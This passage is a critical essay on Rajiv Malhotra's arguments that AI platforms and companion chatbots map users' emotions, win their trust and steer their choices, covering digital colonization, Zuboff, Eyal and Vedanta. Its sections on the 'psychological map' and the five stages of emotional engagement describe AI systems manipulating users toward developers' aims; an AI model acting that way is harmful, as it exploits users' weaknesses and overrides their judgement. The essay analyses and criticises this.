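# Rajiv Malhotra on AI, psychological manipulation and the loss of human agency

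## Who is Rajiv Malhotra, and why does he say AI gives a few companies power over minds?

Rajiv Malhotra is an Indian-American author and the founder of the Infinity Foundation, a nonprofit in Princeton, New Jersey. Since 2021 he has argued that artificial intelligence lets a few companies learn what each person wants and fears, and that the companies use this knowledge to steer people's choices. He believes people lose agency as a result. By agency he means the capacity to form their own aims and choose by them, which he often calls "free will". His argument starts from the business model of companies such as Google and Facebook and ends with Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy.

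In the introduction to his book on AI, which he reprints along with long excerpts on the web page *The 5 Battlegrounds*, Malhotra describes a childhood love of physics and philosophy. He then did graduate study in computer science in the United States, specializing in AI in the early 1970s, when students wrote algorithms for games like chess and the best program could barely beat an average player. He later spent some years in the information technology industry, and in 1994 he set up the Infinity Foundation to promote dialogue between Eastern and Western schools of thought. After that he wrote mostly about Indian civilization. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, a 2021 interview with the same title as his book, he told Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya that he had returned to AI only about five years earlier. His technical training is decades older than the methods he writes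 about.

His theme in the years between was what he calls Western universalism. In *The threats of 'Western Universalism'*, a review of the AI book, Balakrishnan (2021) explains the term as Western intellectuals' habit of taking their own history as the reference point for all humanity. One example is the comparison of Black Lives Matter with the struggles of dalits, the people at the bottom of India's caste order. Malhotra objects that jati, the Indian system of communities by birth, is not the same as racism.

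Readers disagree about Malhotra's writing on Hinduism. The Indologist Koenraad Elst is among the supporters who endorse him on *AI & The Future of Power*, the website for his AI book. According to a magazine profile in *Rajiv Malhotra A Brief Biography* (2025), his writing attacks university scholars of India, who he believes undermine the country's unity. Malhotra says in AI and Faith's *A Dharma Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* that Hindus who want to "decolonize" the study of India are often branded as nationalists.

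In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, Malhotra (2021) extends the same dispute to technology. The 520-page book, published in January 2021, covers five "battlegrounds": jobs and economic development, power among nations, psychological control of people's choices, the nature of the self, and the future of India. The argument about manipulation appears in the third and fourth, on agency and the self, but also draws on the economics of the first.

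Indian reviewers received the book as a warning. A news agency review in Lokmat Times was titled *'Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power' a grim wake-up call* (2021). Balakrishnan thought Malhotra's computing background made his view "worth a careful read", and noted that about a hundred of the book's pages are appendix, notes, glossary, bibliography and index. But Balakrishnan mostly restates the five warnings and does not test them.

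### How free services pay for more AI

Malhotra's economic premise is a loop, which he sets out most briefly in a newspaper column, Free Press Journal's *AI its social impact India needs a wakeup call on artificial intelligence*. The loop begins with a platform, meaning a company that brings users, sellers and advertisers together online and records what they do. The platform offers free search, email and social networking, and he writes that the public naively attributes this to generosity.

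Users give the company data instead of money. The company builds a profile of each person's finances, relationships, beliefs and emotional triggers from what they click, buy and write, and from whom they know. It uses the data to train algorithms that predict what a person will do next and which message might change that behavior. Advertisers pay for the chance to change it, with money that once went to newspapers and television, and this income funds more AI. In the 2021 interview, Malhotra said that Facebook can invest so much in AI because advertising funds it, and he doubted that any government would finance work on that scale. Better algorithms keep users on the platform longer, so they produce more data, which the company uses to improve the algorithms further.

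New companies have trouble competing because the established ones already hold the data. In facial recognition, Malhotra says, the established companies have trained their systems on hundreds of millions of faces. Users have trouble leaving a platform because they have spent years building a following that they cannot take with them. In *The 5 Battlegrounds*, Malhotra quotes a 2019 United Nations report, according to which the United States and China accounted for 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms and at least 75% of the cloud computing market.

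Malhotra is right that Google and Facebook earn most of their money from advertising and spend heavily on AI. He goes too far when he writes that the big technology companies are the richest in the world because they captured the advertising market, since Apple earns most of its money from devices and Amazon from retail and cloud computing. His argument has a more serious gap between predicting what people will do and controlling it. Advertisers pay for influence, but their payments don't show how much of it they get. A campaign that changes the mind of one person in a thousand can repay its cost if hundreds of millions of people see it, even though the other 999 go on choosing as before. We would therefore expect large profits whether platforms manipulate people powerfully or only very weakly but at enormous scale.

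The loop also fits the social media companies of 2021 better than it fits a company that charges its users for AI. Banerjea's *Tech Leaders Discussion on Rajiv Malhotra’s AI Book* summarizes a panel where Malhotra came close to making this point. He complained that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, so that others would have to pay to use it. A company that earns its money from such fees has less reason to sell influence over its customers. It can still become very powerful, though not through the loop he describes.

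The main dispute on that panel was whether a few owners can keep the technology to themselves. M. Vidyasagar, a former director of the Indian defence research agency's centre for AI and robotics, said Indians would continue to have access to the AI tools they needed because the tools are open source, meaning that anyone may download and adapt them. Malhotra answered that IBM's Watson system was not open source, and that the thousands of person-years spent building and testing it would be hard to repeat. Shailesh Kumar, chief data scientist at the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio, gave a reason to distrust free software, saying that a company gives a tool away when it knows outsiders cannot use it to compete. Google released TensorFlow, its machine-learning toolkit, but kept the data that made the toolkit valuable.

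*Today's AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow*, a 2026 opinion piece in Hindustan Times, has since supported Vidyasagar's side of the argument. It argues that AI is becoming cheap enough to own and run, which gives customers less reason to keep renting it from large companies. Training a leading model may take enormous computing resources, but using it does not require repeating the training. If that is right, those companies' control over AI models should weaken. Cheaper AI would do much less to weaken a social network, whose power comes from its users and its records of them.

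### The East India Company and the "Google devata"

Malhotra concludes from the loop that private companies are gaining a kind of political power that used to belong to states. He calls this the return of the East India Company, the English trading company founded in 1600 that went on to rule much of India. As he tells it, a modest business seeking profitable trade ended up collecting taxes, operating courts and running an army across many Indian kingdoms. He expects some technology companies to become more powerful than many nations, though less visibly, by deciding who gets access to the new technology and on what terms.

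Parts of the comparison with the East India Company fit well. Platforms act as judges of their own decisions, since a user whose account is suspended or whose post is hidden has to appeal to the same company that did it. Malhotra says this has happened to him many times, and he likens the platforms' position to that of the East India Company when it settled the affairs of the Rajas, the Indian princes. The pattern of trade also looks similar, because poorer countries hand over raw data for free and buy back the products that foreign firms make from it. Malhotra also sees local elites helping foreigners, as they did under the Company. Balakrishnan quotes his remark that the Company built its empire "largely with the help of myopic and selfish" Indian leaders.

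Malhotra also describes this power in religious terms, writing of the "Google devata", the "Facebook devata" and the "Twitter devata". A devata is a Hindu deity, and in his comparison it hands out knowledge and favours to grateful people. On the panel he extended the comparison to the agamas, the texts that govern the worship of a temple's deity. He said that a user whom the platform has punished cannot argue with an algorithm and can only learn the rituals that keep it happy. The comparison aptly describes how people try to satisfy a ranking system that nobody explains to them, but it does not show that they have stopped thinking for themselves.

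Malhotra's comparison with the East India Company fails because technology companies don't use force. He concedes that they "will not wield military power, at least not directly", but the difference is larger than this suggests. A farmer in Bengal who refused to pay the Company's taxes faced its soldiers, while someone who leaves Facebook loses contacts and an audience, which can hurt, but faces no physical force.

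Governments can also still give platforms orders, as several examples from Malhotra and his fellow panellists show. India banned a number of Chinese apps after a border conflict and told social media companies to appoint staff in India to handle complaints. It also made the digital giants build data centres in the country, although Kumar considered these two or three generations out of date. China kept foreign platforms out from the start. A country's dependence on these platforms is therefore partly its own government's choice. Malhotra would probably agree, since he spends much of the book scolding India's leaders for it. He also exaggerates the history. He writes that the Company controlled more territory than any European government, but the Russian Empire was several times larger than India.

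The remaining part of Malhotra's comparison between the platforms and the East India Company concerns how they gain power. The Company had troops, while the platforms have what he calls a psychological map, a predictive model of one person's desires and weak points. The platforms' lack of an army hardly matters if the map gives them real command over people's choices, but the comparison is mostly rhetoric if the map only gives advertisers a modest edge in selling shoes.

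### Owners, not runaway machines

Malhotra states in the book that AI systems are not conscious and that intelligence can exist without consciousness, and he does not worry about machines becoming conscious. Asked in 2021 about artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people across most mental tasks, he said it was nearer than many thought and would arrive gradually. But he was more concerned about practical, near-term systems that companies were closing off, since research on general intelligence was still academic and largely open. He sometimes writes as if machines themselves were taking charge of people's lives, but elsewhere he says that "a small number of individuals and business entities" own and control them.

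Malhotra has a second reason to care who owns AI, which relates to Western universalism. He thinks whoever trains a system also decides what it treats as normal. His example in the essay for AI and Faith is the swastika, an old sign of good fortune for Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs. He says an algorithm trained on Western writing links it with Nazism, and that platforms often ban posts that contain it, though he doesn't say how often. In China's case, he thinks the government supplies the values rather than a company's owners.

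This focus on owners is in tension with another point he made in 2021, when discussing who should be liable for harm done by an algorithm. He said that nobody can explain the logic of a system that has learned from huge numbers of examples and changes with each new batch of data. If so, the owners do not fully understand their own systems. A system that a company trained only to keep people watching might end up exploiting them in a way that no executive ordered or even noticed. Malhotra's account allows for this, but he seldom distinguishes it from deliberate manipulation, which calls for a different remedy.

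### Digital colonization, and what he has added since 2021

Malhotra predicts that countries without such owners will face digital colonization, meaning dependence on platforms and AI from the United States and China. He wrote in 2021 that Indians mostly buy Chinese hardware and use it to reach American platforms. He ties this to agency because a profile that helps an advertiser could also help a political party win votes or a foreign intelligence service blackmail an official. In the AI and Faith essay, he describes a division between individuals as well as nations, and foresees "a two-tiered humanity: colonizers and colonized".

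He had worked out nearly all of this before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The book and the interview date from 2021. The newspaper column is undated but refers to rules for social media companies that India had just announced. The AI and Faith essay is also undated, but it mentions 75 years of Indian independence, so it was probably written around 2022.

Malhotra's argument has changed little since chatbots spread. In 2023 Malhotra, Sastry and Sudarshan published *The Power of Future Machines*, a collection of essays by military, policy and other experts who build on the framework of the 2021 book. Malhotra's contributions include a preface and a conversation about the same battlegrounds. In early 2024 his foundation was still releasing videos to publicize the existing AI book, according to Infinity Foundation's *IF newsletter March 2024 quarter* (2024). The topics of an undated podcast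 interview, Bharatvaarta's *India Is Losing the AI War*, include digital colonization and India's failure to build its own AI platforms.

Malhotra (2026) returned to the subject in April 2026 in *India's Sovereignty in a Changing World Order*, an episode of his podcast Kurukshetra, where he warned of digital colonization by the United States and China. The speakers compared Indian engineers who work for foreign companies to sepoys, the Indian soldiers who served in the East India Company's army. The podcast released a second panel that day. *Who Shapes India's Self-Understanding?* (2026) touched on digital systems and the way Indians see themselves, but Malhotra is not among its named speakers.

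Recent reporting supports Malhotra's claim that India depends on foreign technology. Governance Now's *AI* (2026) describes India as among the fastest adopters of AI but still heavily reliant on technology from elsewhere. Its AI systems run on foreign chips from Nvidia and Google, according to CESCUBE's *AI and the Securitization of Critical Infrastructure*, although the government now backs Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. But people in a country that imports all its chips can still make up their own minds. Malhotra's argument that foreign ownership leads to a loss of agency therefore depends on the platforms having as much influence over individual choices as he claims.

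## How, in his account, does a platform take over a person's choices?

In chapter 4 of his book, "The Battle for Agency", Malhotra explains how platforms get this influence. A company watches a person, finds out what moves them, gives them something they want and then becomes hard to leave. He describes these steps over some thirty pages without numbering them, but a reader can put them in order. Asha, an invented user who will illustrate the steps, is 29, keeps the accounts of a small firm in Pune and has never been abroad.

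### From the first click to autopilot

Asha watches travel videos on a free platform most evenings. At first, the platform only records what she watches, when she stops and what she types. Malhotra also lists voice, handwriting and biometrics among the data companies collect.

Then the company starts to experiment. Malhotra writes in *The 5 Battlegrounds* (from page 165) that machine-learning systems score how likely users are to look away from what they are reading, and track which pop-up messages distract them best. The company shows Asha a cheap fare, a warning about visa rules and a notice that a stranger has praised her comment. She ignores the fare but opens the notice within seconds, especially after ten at night. Malhotra says companies also send out stimuli simply to measure the emotional response, so some messages need not sell anything.

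The company builds the psychological map from thousands of these reactions. Asha's map predicts that praise will hold her attention and that she gives in most easily late in the evening. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power Quotes*, a collection of passages from the book, Malhotra gives two reasons why machines may know people better than people know themselves. People can't see their own unconscious, and machines remember more for longer. The point about memory is sound, but the one about the unconscious is weaker, since predicting that Asha will click at eleven at night doesn't show whether she is lonely or just passing the time.

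Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* defends a more careful version of the claim. She argues that if emotions play an important part in reasoning, a system that can accurately recognize and predict them could be used to manipulate people and restrict their agency. But she also discusses systems that have too little information to guarantee an accurate prediction. If Asha's map has too little information, it may steer her badly or not at all.

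Malhotra's most striking example of monitoring in *AI and the Battle for Agency*, Rupa Publications' extract from the chapter, is a patent that Microsoft filed for in 2013 and updated in 2016. The patent describes devices that learn a user's normal behavior and watch for deviations, such as excessive shouting on the phone. The devices could then alert doctors, caregivers, insurers or the police. Malhotra reasonably asks who would decide what is normal. But companies patent many things they never build, so the filing shows little more than interest in such a system.

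The company then fills Asha's feed with people who left office jobs to travel, and suggests a group whose members admire her photographs of Pune. Malhotra calls this kind of hook "a perceived benefit that the target group cannot resist". She pays nothing for it, and she does enjoy it.

Leaving then becomes harder. Asha posts four hundred photographs and makes real friends in the group. Malhotra says that exciting conversations on a platform can become a precious part of someone's social life, which they would have to rebuild from nothing elsewhere.

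By now Asha also relies on the platform for small decisions. She lets it pick the next video, then a restaurant, then the hotel for her first trip to Vietnam. Nothing goes wrong, so she checks its suggestions less. Malhotra calls the end state autopilot and admits its appeal. He writes that delegating to a machine is "like trusting a friend" and frees the mind for more important things. But in the part that begins on page 168, he predicts that consumers and voters will one day "make very few free choices". The company also feeds Asha's reactions back into the model, which makes it more accurate for the next round.

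Some of these steps are easy to believe, since large internet companies routinely record behavior, test messages and use the results. The step from hotels to votes is doubtful. Asha let the platform choose her hotel because she didn't much care and would notice a bad choice on the first night. She may care a great deal about who governs her state, and Malhotra doesn't explain why her trust should extend to that decision. The platform could still affect her vote through the news it shows her, but then it would be influencing a choice she believes she is making herself, rather than one she has delegated.

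### Five stages of emotional engagement

Malhotra also describes how a machine might win someone's trust. Rupa Publications gives his five stages in full:

1. The machine learns about the user's emotions and builds a map of likely responses.
2. It forms an emotional relationship, which the user comes to trust.
3. It gives intimate advice, at first on harmless matters.
4. It takes the place of human company.
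5. It steers the user's behavior toward what its developers want.

Malhotra wrote the list, like the rest of the book, before chatbots were in general use. Companion programs such as Replika already existed, but most people had never had a long conversation with a machine. The social media of 2020 hardly fits the list, since a feed of wedding photographs and news doesn't give intimate advice or pretend to be a friend, while a chatbot can do both. To his credit, the three middle stages describe the present better than they described the time when he wrote them.

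He also makes the sensible point, in the part that begins on page 156, that such machines need not handle emotions perfectly, because people don't either. A machine that handles them about as well as a person does could replace people in this work, or at least assist them.

Suppose Asha starts telling a chatbot about her job. It remembers that her manager humiliated her, and it suggests a walk. A month later it suggests that she resign. After a year she talks to it more than to her sister. A well-meant counselling program might go just as far, so this becomes manipulation only at the last stage, when the developer's aims replace hers. Malhotra treats that stage as the natural end of the sequence, but it depends on what the developer wants. A developer that relies on subscription fees may only want her to keep talking, which is still steering, but much narrower than telling her how to vote.

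The five stages help explain how someone could go from taking a platform's advice on hotels to taking its advice on how to vote. On a social network, the company decides what Asha sees, whereas with a chatbot she asks a question and follows the answer. Someone who has trusted a chatbot's advice about her career might well ask it about an election.

### Happy morons, digital slavery and aestheticized power

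Malhotra thinks this process also damages people's minds. In the section beginning on page 161, he writes that people search online instead of remembering, so their memories waste away. He says their attention spans also shorten and their study habits decline, while likes and followers inflate their egos until their self-esteem depends on the platform. He calls the result moronization, the "dumbing down of large portions of humanity", and thinks it is unlikely to reverse.

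The word covers two different things, memory and attention. Asha may no longer know her sister's phone number and still read a long novel in a weekend, and Malhotra doesn't explain why weaker memory should shorten her attention. Plato's Socrates worried that writing would make people forgetful, but writing turned out to have other uses. Asha's need for praise matters more to Malhotra's argument, because it gives the company something to withhold.

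In the part that begins on page 177, he uses the name "happy morons" for users whom platforms manage with inducements or threats based on their maps. At an Indian education conference in 2021, he said the perfect "moron" lets Netflix choose the film and lets a network work out whom to date and where to go on vacation. He calls these users "happy" because people whose desires are satisfied have little reason to object.

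It also makes his theory hard to test. If Asha says she is content, Malhotra can treat her contentment as a symptom. In a 2021 article that *The 5 Battlegrounds* reprints, he writes that people told they are surrendering control of their lives "usually dismiss it as a conspiracy theory". Perhaps they do, but some of them may be right to dismiss it. He offers no way to tell a contented moron from someone who has thought about the bargain and likes it.

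His harshest phrase is "digital slavery". People "surrender their agency and willingly enter" it, he writes, while social media serves as "the newest opium of the masses". As evidence he points to Facebook, which uses tens of thousands of factors to arrange each user's feed and boasts to advertisers about how well it can influence emotions. But Facebook has a strong incentive to exaggerate that ability to advertisers.

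Reviewers disagreed about the phrase "digital slavery". One who also wrote a column for Forbes's website found this chapter more realistic than the one on the self, and thought Malhotra described well the risk that a few people will get even better at manipulating the many, but that he goes "a bit far" with digital slavery. The review appeared on LinkedIn on January 26, 2021, according to *Reviews & Media Coverage*, the press list on Malhotra's website, which doesn't name the reviewer. In a *Book Review* in the journal Current Science, another reviewer asked whether people will become "slaves of technology", and thought Malhotra had argued the point too well for anyone to dismiss it as hyperbole.

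The Forbes columnist is closer to the truth. "Addiction", which Malhotra also uses, would have been a better word. A heavy smoker has lost some control over smoking but still chooses her work, her friends and her vote.

The last of these ideas is the aestheticization of power (from page 185), which means winning people over by appealing to their feelings, against their practical interests. The phrase recalls the critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote in the 1930s that fascism made politics aesthetic by letting the masses express themselves without changing who owned property. Malhotra says the strategy "pushes emotional buttons", and that platforms now do this with experiences tailored to each person's weaknesses.

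His plainest example is a swindler who wins someone's affection and then takes their money. His other examples fit less well. A country that offers military support to station its troops abroad is offering a practical benefit. He also cites missionaries who give gifts to poor people, convert them and turn them into a bloc of voters. But a gift in a time of need is also a practical benefit, and Malhotra assumes that the converts had no good reasons of their own for converting.

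### What he takes from Zuboff and Eyal

Malhotra's account of data draws most on Shoshana Zuboff, the social psychologist who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that companies treat human experience as free raw material and turn it into data about behavior. They use some of the data to improve their services. They use the rest, which she calls behavioral surplus, to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to other businesses. Competition for better predictions then pushes the companies to shape behavior, because that is the surest way to predict it. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that led players to real shops and restaurants that had paid for the visits.

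Malhotra takes from Zuboff the idea that free services are a hoax, the comparison of data collection to theft and the phrase "bloodless coup from above". He quotes at length from her 2020 New York Times essay and represents her fairly. But she puts more weight on secrecy. In her book, companies take surplus behavioral data by methods designed to keep people ignorant, while in his they also bribe people with pleasure. The companies she describes don't much care what people feel as long as their behavior is predictable. Malhotra adds the emotional bond, declining mental abilities and the danger of foreign ownership. Chatbots have made the emotional bond look more important than it did in 2021.

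He draws on Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a manual for app designers, to explain the hook itself. Eyal describes a four-part cycle that starts with a trigger, at first a notification and later a feeling such as boredom. The user takes a simple action, such as opening the app, and gets a variable reward, which keeps them looking because they can't predict it. Then they add something to the app, such as a photograph or a new contact. This investment makes the app more valuable to them and sets up the next trigger. Asha sees a notification and taps it. Sometimes she finds praise and sometimes nothing, and she posts another picture, which will bring the next notification.

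Malhotra's summary of Eyal includes the hook and the investment but omits the variable reward, which best explains why people keep checking their phones. He also makes the book sound more sinister than it is by writing that the aim is to map users' vulnerabilities and create a "customized AI intervention" for each desire. In Eyal's cycle, the designer looks for a discomfort that many people share and offers them all the same relief, which doesn't require mapping each user. Eyal also asks designers whether they would use the product themselves and whether it improves users' lives, although the designers judge their own answers. Malhotra gets his more threatening version by combining Eyal's cycle with the data collection that Zuboff describes.

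Other writers would call much of this nudging. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes behavior without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning cake is not. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined "hypernudge" for a nudge that runs on large amounts of data. The software tracks how each person responds and keeps rearranging their options accordingly.

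In *The 5 Battlegrounds*, Malhotra writes about hooks, inducements and manipulation, and uses neither "nudge" nor "hypernudge". "Hypernudge" is a reader's term, but it describes well how Asha's platform tests her and adjusts. "Nudge" fits badly because a nudge must be easy to avoid, and a platform no longer is once it has made itself hard to leave. Sunstein himself separates nudges from manipulation in a later book, *Manipulation*, where he treats "dark patterns", designs that can trick people into giving up time and money, as a threat.

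### When is letting a machine choose a loss of agency?

Malhotra says that people cannot resist the lure, that they surrender willingly, and that the transfer of power is "both gradual and unconscious". These claims are hard to combine, because Asha hardly chose if she could not have refused, and it is odd to call her willing if she didn't notice. Malhotra sometimes makes the last two claims in one sentence. In the 2021 article, for example, he writes that most people "happily and voluntarily" give up private data, "often without realising it".

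"Irresistible" is too strong. Malhotra writes that people anchored in dharma, roughly a life of right conduct, are less likely to be swayed, so he must think that some people can resist. The word can also excuse people from responsibility for the systems they build and submit to. *Digital Appeasement*, a New Atlantis review of a different book about online systems, makes this objection to talk of an "irresistible" slide into dystopia.

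The other two claims can both be true, because Asha agreed to only part of what happened. She was glad to have the videos and the hotel tip and to post her photographs, but nobody asked whether she wanted a company to find out when she is at her lowest and make use of it.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write on the ethics of technology, describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. They distinguish it from persuasion, which openly gives a person reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes the alternatives. They argue that digital tools are well suited to manipulation because people stop noticing a familiar device and attend only to what is on it.

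Suppose Asha asks for a quiet hotel near the station for under 3,000 rupees, and the platform finds one. She set the goal and can check whether the hotel meets it, so she has used her agency to save herself an evening. Now suppose the platform waits until she has had a bad day, then shows her a more expensive hotel and warns that only three rooms are left, because its map of her predicts that she will buy. She taps the same button both times, but the second time the company has chosen the moment and the message to get past her judgement.

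We therefore can't measure someone's agency by counting the choices they leave to a machine, although Malhotra's image of autopilot suggests we can. Polcumpally, who reviewed the book as a doctoral student in India, reads it as predicting a gradual but eventually complete transfer of agency. He compares the book with an essay by the sociologist Bruno Latour about door-closers and seat belts. People are glad to let a spring shut a door, while a car that won't start until the driver buckles up enforces somebody else's rule. Even the car isn't manipulative, because the driver knows exactly what the rule is.

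Malhotra also complains that Indians commonly give up their agency to gurus, parents and public icons, and he thinks this habit makes them vulnerable to AI that offers the same comfort. If he is right, the problem predates AI, and people who stop using it may go back to letting other people decide for them.

Malhotra's worries go beyond hidden influence. Asha could read a full and honest account of how the platform works, accept it, and find five years later that she can no longer plan a trip alone, even though nobody has manipulated her. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end all their later freedom. Asha's case is much milder, since she could relearn how to plan trips with a little practice.

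Malhotra treats manipulation and dependence as one problem, but they need different remedies. If the company had to tell Asha when and why it was targeting her, it would be harder for it to exploit her bad days. But disclosure wouldn't teach her to plan a trip, or make it easier to leave a platform where she has four hundred photographs and a circle of friends.

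## Why does he think people lose their understanding of themselves, and what does he propose?

Malhotra would still worry about Asha even if she relearned how to plan a trip and persuaded her friends to move to another site. In his book's chapter "The Battle for Self", he argues that people who let machines measure and supply their moods lose touch with who they are. He calls this conflict Algorithm versus Being and thinks it is "the real clash of civilisations".

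### Algorithm versus Being

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, like a recipe. In the book's *Introduction*, Malhotra asks whether nature consists only of algorithms or whether some things, such as "exalted spiritual experiences", go beyond them. He says many technologists have decided that living things are only algorithms. They see each organ as a network of algorithms that break down into smaller ones, and none of the pieces has a self.

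On this view, people feel like selves only because the feeling helped their ancestors survive. In *Battleground 4*, Malhotra compares this feeling to team spirit, because an army whose soldiers share an identity is more likely to win.

If Asha's loneliness is only a physical process, a company can measure it, model it and sell her something that changes it. Malhotra therefore expects the corporate giants of the future to "deconstruct people into separately manageable biological processes". One firm might sell Asha calm and another a feeling of companionship, and neither would need to ask whether these feelings suit her life.

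But companies can alter feelings whatever feelings ultimately are. Wine lifted people's moods long before anyone compared the brain to a computer, and it also affects people who believe in souls. Malhotra's point about attitudes is more plausible. Someone who thinks of sadness as faulty chemistry may see little wrong with letting a company adjust it.

In his essay for AI and Faith, he adds that the success of AI is tilting the debate about consciousness toward materialism, after decades in which Hindu and Buddhist teachers had built a following in the West. AI may have made materialism more popular, but if intelligence can exist without consciousness, as he holds, an intelligent machine is not evidence either way about whether consciousness is physical.

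Kush Varshney, an AI researcher at IBM, reaches a similar conclusion from within Vedanta in *AI Governance and Vedānta* (AI and Faith, 2026). Vedanta treats the mind, the intellect and the everyday identity as subtle kinds of matter. It groups them with the body and separates all of them from pure consciousness. On this view, a thinking machine is another arrangement of matter. Varshney writes that it can act but can't experience the results of its actions. He thinks Western thought has more trouble with AI because it doesn't separate the mind from the soul, so it has to say either that machines have souls or that people are machines.

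Malhotra says the threat from AI is especially acute for the dharma traditions, by which he means Hinduism, Buddhism, Jainism and Sikhism. His reason is mostly practical, in that these traditions ask people to look for the divine within themselves, and he thinks AI will keep them too entertained to do this. If Varshney is right, however, AI should trouble Hindu philosophers less than most others.

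### What Vedanta finds beneath the ego

Vedanta, like materialism, breaks the self down into parts. It teaches that a person with moods, opinions and a job only seems to be a single self. The seeker examines the body, thoughts and emotions, and then asks who is examining them. Malhotra lists four ways to pursue this question: knowledge, deep meditation, action without any sense of being the agent, and complete surrender of the ego to the divine. When the ego dissolves, the seeker recognizes the Atman, the permanent Self from which all experience springs, whereas a materialist finds nothing beyond the parts.

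Malhotra believes AI draws people away from this inquiry. The dharma traditions teach that the highest bliss lies within a person and advise giving up sensory pleasures, while technology companies offer more and more of these pleasures through virtual reality, wearable devices and eventually implants. He concedes that these technologies could relieve depression and suicidal thoughts, but he also expects the entertainment industry to use them and people other than the user to control some of them.

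He also thinks platforms are replacing the teachers and texts that used to guide the search. At the 2021 education conference, which he covers in *AI & Its Social Impact*, he said young people have "outsourced the criteria of truth to social media", where the person with the most followers is considered right. He considers the dharma traditions more exposed than Christianity or Islam because they have no single book with final authority and their institutions are weak. In his view, whoever trains an algorithm can choose among rival texts and set believers against one another.

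Popularity is a poor test of truth, but teachers competed for followers and rich patrons long before the internet. Online platforms also let an accountant in Pune hear lectures on the Upanishads, the texts Vedanta is based on, from teachers she would never have met. Malhotra himself uses a podcast to spread his ideas.

An obvious objection is that a tradition which teaches that the ego is false, and that it is good to act without a sense of being the agent, seems a poor basis for lamenting the loss of agency. If Asha lets Google choose for her until she no longer feels that she is choosing, she might seem to have reached a state similar to the one the tradition recommends.

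Malhotra argues that taking the self apart can have opposite results. A spiritual seeker gives up the ego and finds something deeper, while a platform inflates the ego with likes and followers and feeds its cravings. Asha on autopilot has therefore lost control of her choices but kept her ego, the reverse of Vedanta's aim. He adds that people anchored in dharma are more aware of the consequences of their actions, so losing the sense of being an agent need not make anyone careless or easy to lead.

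This is a good answer, and Hindu scripture offers some support for it. In the Bhagavad Gita, the god Krishna teaches the warrior Arjuna to act without craving the results, then tells him to think over this teaching and do as he wishes. The Brahma Sutras, on which every major school of Vedanta comments, include an argument that the self must be an agent, because otherwise scripture's commands would be pointless. The schools disagree about whether agency is part of the self's deepest nature.

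Surrender poses a difficulty for Malhotra, who needs a way to tell good surrender from bad. A few verses after leaving Arjuna free to choose, Krishna asks Arjuna to take refuge in him alone. Believers often learn what such surrender requires from a human teacher, who may be a fraud. Saying that good surrender is "to the divine" doesn't help, since a fraud would say the same. A better test is whether the teacher hides his aims and exploits his followers' weaknesses, and this test works equally well for Google.

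That test doesn't depend on the Atman, and a reader who rejects Vedanta can keep much more than the test. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in caring about which of their desires move them to act. An addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. Asha needs some time and quiet to ask whether she wants to be someone who checks her phone for praise at eleven at night, and a platform that fills every idle moment leaves her little of either. Smith makes a similar argument without Vedanta in *You Are Not An Algorithm*. He advises people to step away from the machines when they form their tastes and opinions, and to drop the "lazy analogy of the self to an algorithm".

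Such a reader can't keep the claim that there is a permanent Self (Atman) to find, or that inner bliss is better than outward pleasure. This changes how we judge Asha's life. The friends she met through her photographs are an outward pleasure, and without the Atman there is no reason to regard them as a distraction.

The Forbes columnist who thought "digital slavery" went too far liked this chapter least. In the review, reprinted on Rajiv Malhotra's website, the columnist calls it "too metaphysical for my taste" and objects to its implied praise for belief systems that predate science. The columnist thinks ethics can come from looking at "what we see works best in the world". The complaint is fair where Malhotra treats the Atman as an established fact. But we can't see what works best until we have decided what we want from life, which is close to the question Malhotra is asking.

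### How humanism defeats itself

Malhotra also has an argument against the main secular alternative. He defines humanism as the view that no truth exists apart from what people have constructed, and liberalism as the form of it that gives the highest authority to individual free will. Liberals trust the voter in politics and the customer in economics. He argues in *The 5 Battlegrounds* (from page 225) that this outlook is destroying itself in five steps:

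1. Humanists assume that the universe has whatever meaning people broadly agree to give it.
2. Liberals set out to empower people, which leads to great advances in science and technology.
3. These advances make people dependent on machines for longer lives, pleasure and a sense of power over nature.
4. A small number of people and companies own the machines, which manage more and more of society, while everyone else voluntarily gives up their free will.
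5. Individuals therefore matter less, and humanism's own products have defeated it.

Many humanists would reject the first step. A humanist who believes torture is wrong even where everybody approves of it doesn't think consensus determines what is right. The fourth step repeats the claim about manipulation, so the argument can be no stronger than the evidence for that claim.

In the fifth step, Malhotra confuses losing power with being wrong. If machines took away everyone's freedom, liberals would have failed to protect it, but freedom would be no less worth having. He evidently agrees, since he calls the loss of free will "the biggest casualty", and his complaint that voters and customers will stop choosing for themselves is a liberal one.

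He forecasts that this process will end in a "crash of civilization". He expects AI to take over social science research and produce a new story about human life, in which it seems normal, even desirable, that people neither work nor choose. Unemployed people will receive food, entertainment and pleasures tailored to them, and will accept these as a gift. Their passivity will clear the way for a small elite of "artificially augmented superhumans". His publisher, Rupa Publications, asks in its online description of the book whether "depopulation" will eventually become unavoidable.

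Malhotra argues that the new story has already begun because some thinkers want to separate social status from work and guarantee everyone's basic needs. This is weak evidence of collapse, since retired people live on pensions without becoming anyone's servants, and a guaranteed income might let Asha leave a manager who humiliates her. The danger depends on who controls the payments and whether the recipients can vote that person out. Malhotra's case would be stronger if he had focused on this, because people whose labor nobody needs can no longer win concessions by going on strike.

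### Did Harari advocate handing decisions to Google?

Much of this argument closely resembles *Homo Deus*, a 2016 book by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, although Malhotra treats Harari as an opponent. A review in Prospect (2016) summarizes Harari as saying that the religion of humanism "will have undone itself". Eliason's page of highlights from the book, also titled *Homo Deus*, includes passages in which Harari describes the upgraded elite as one of three threats to liberalism.

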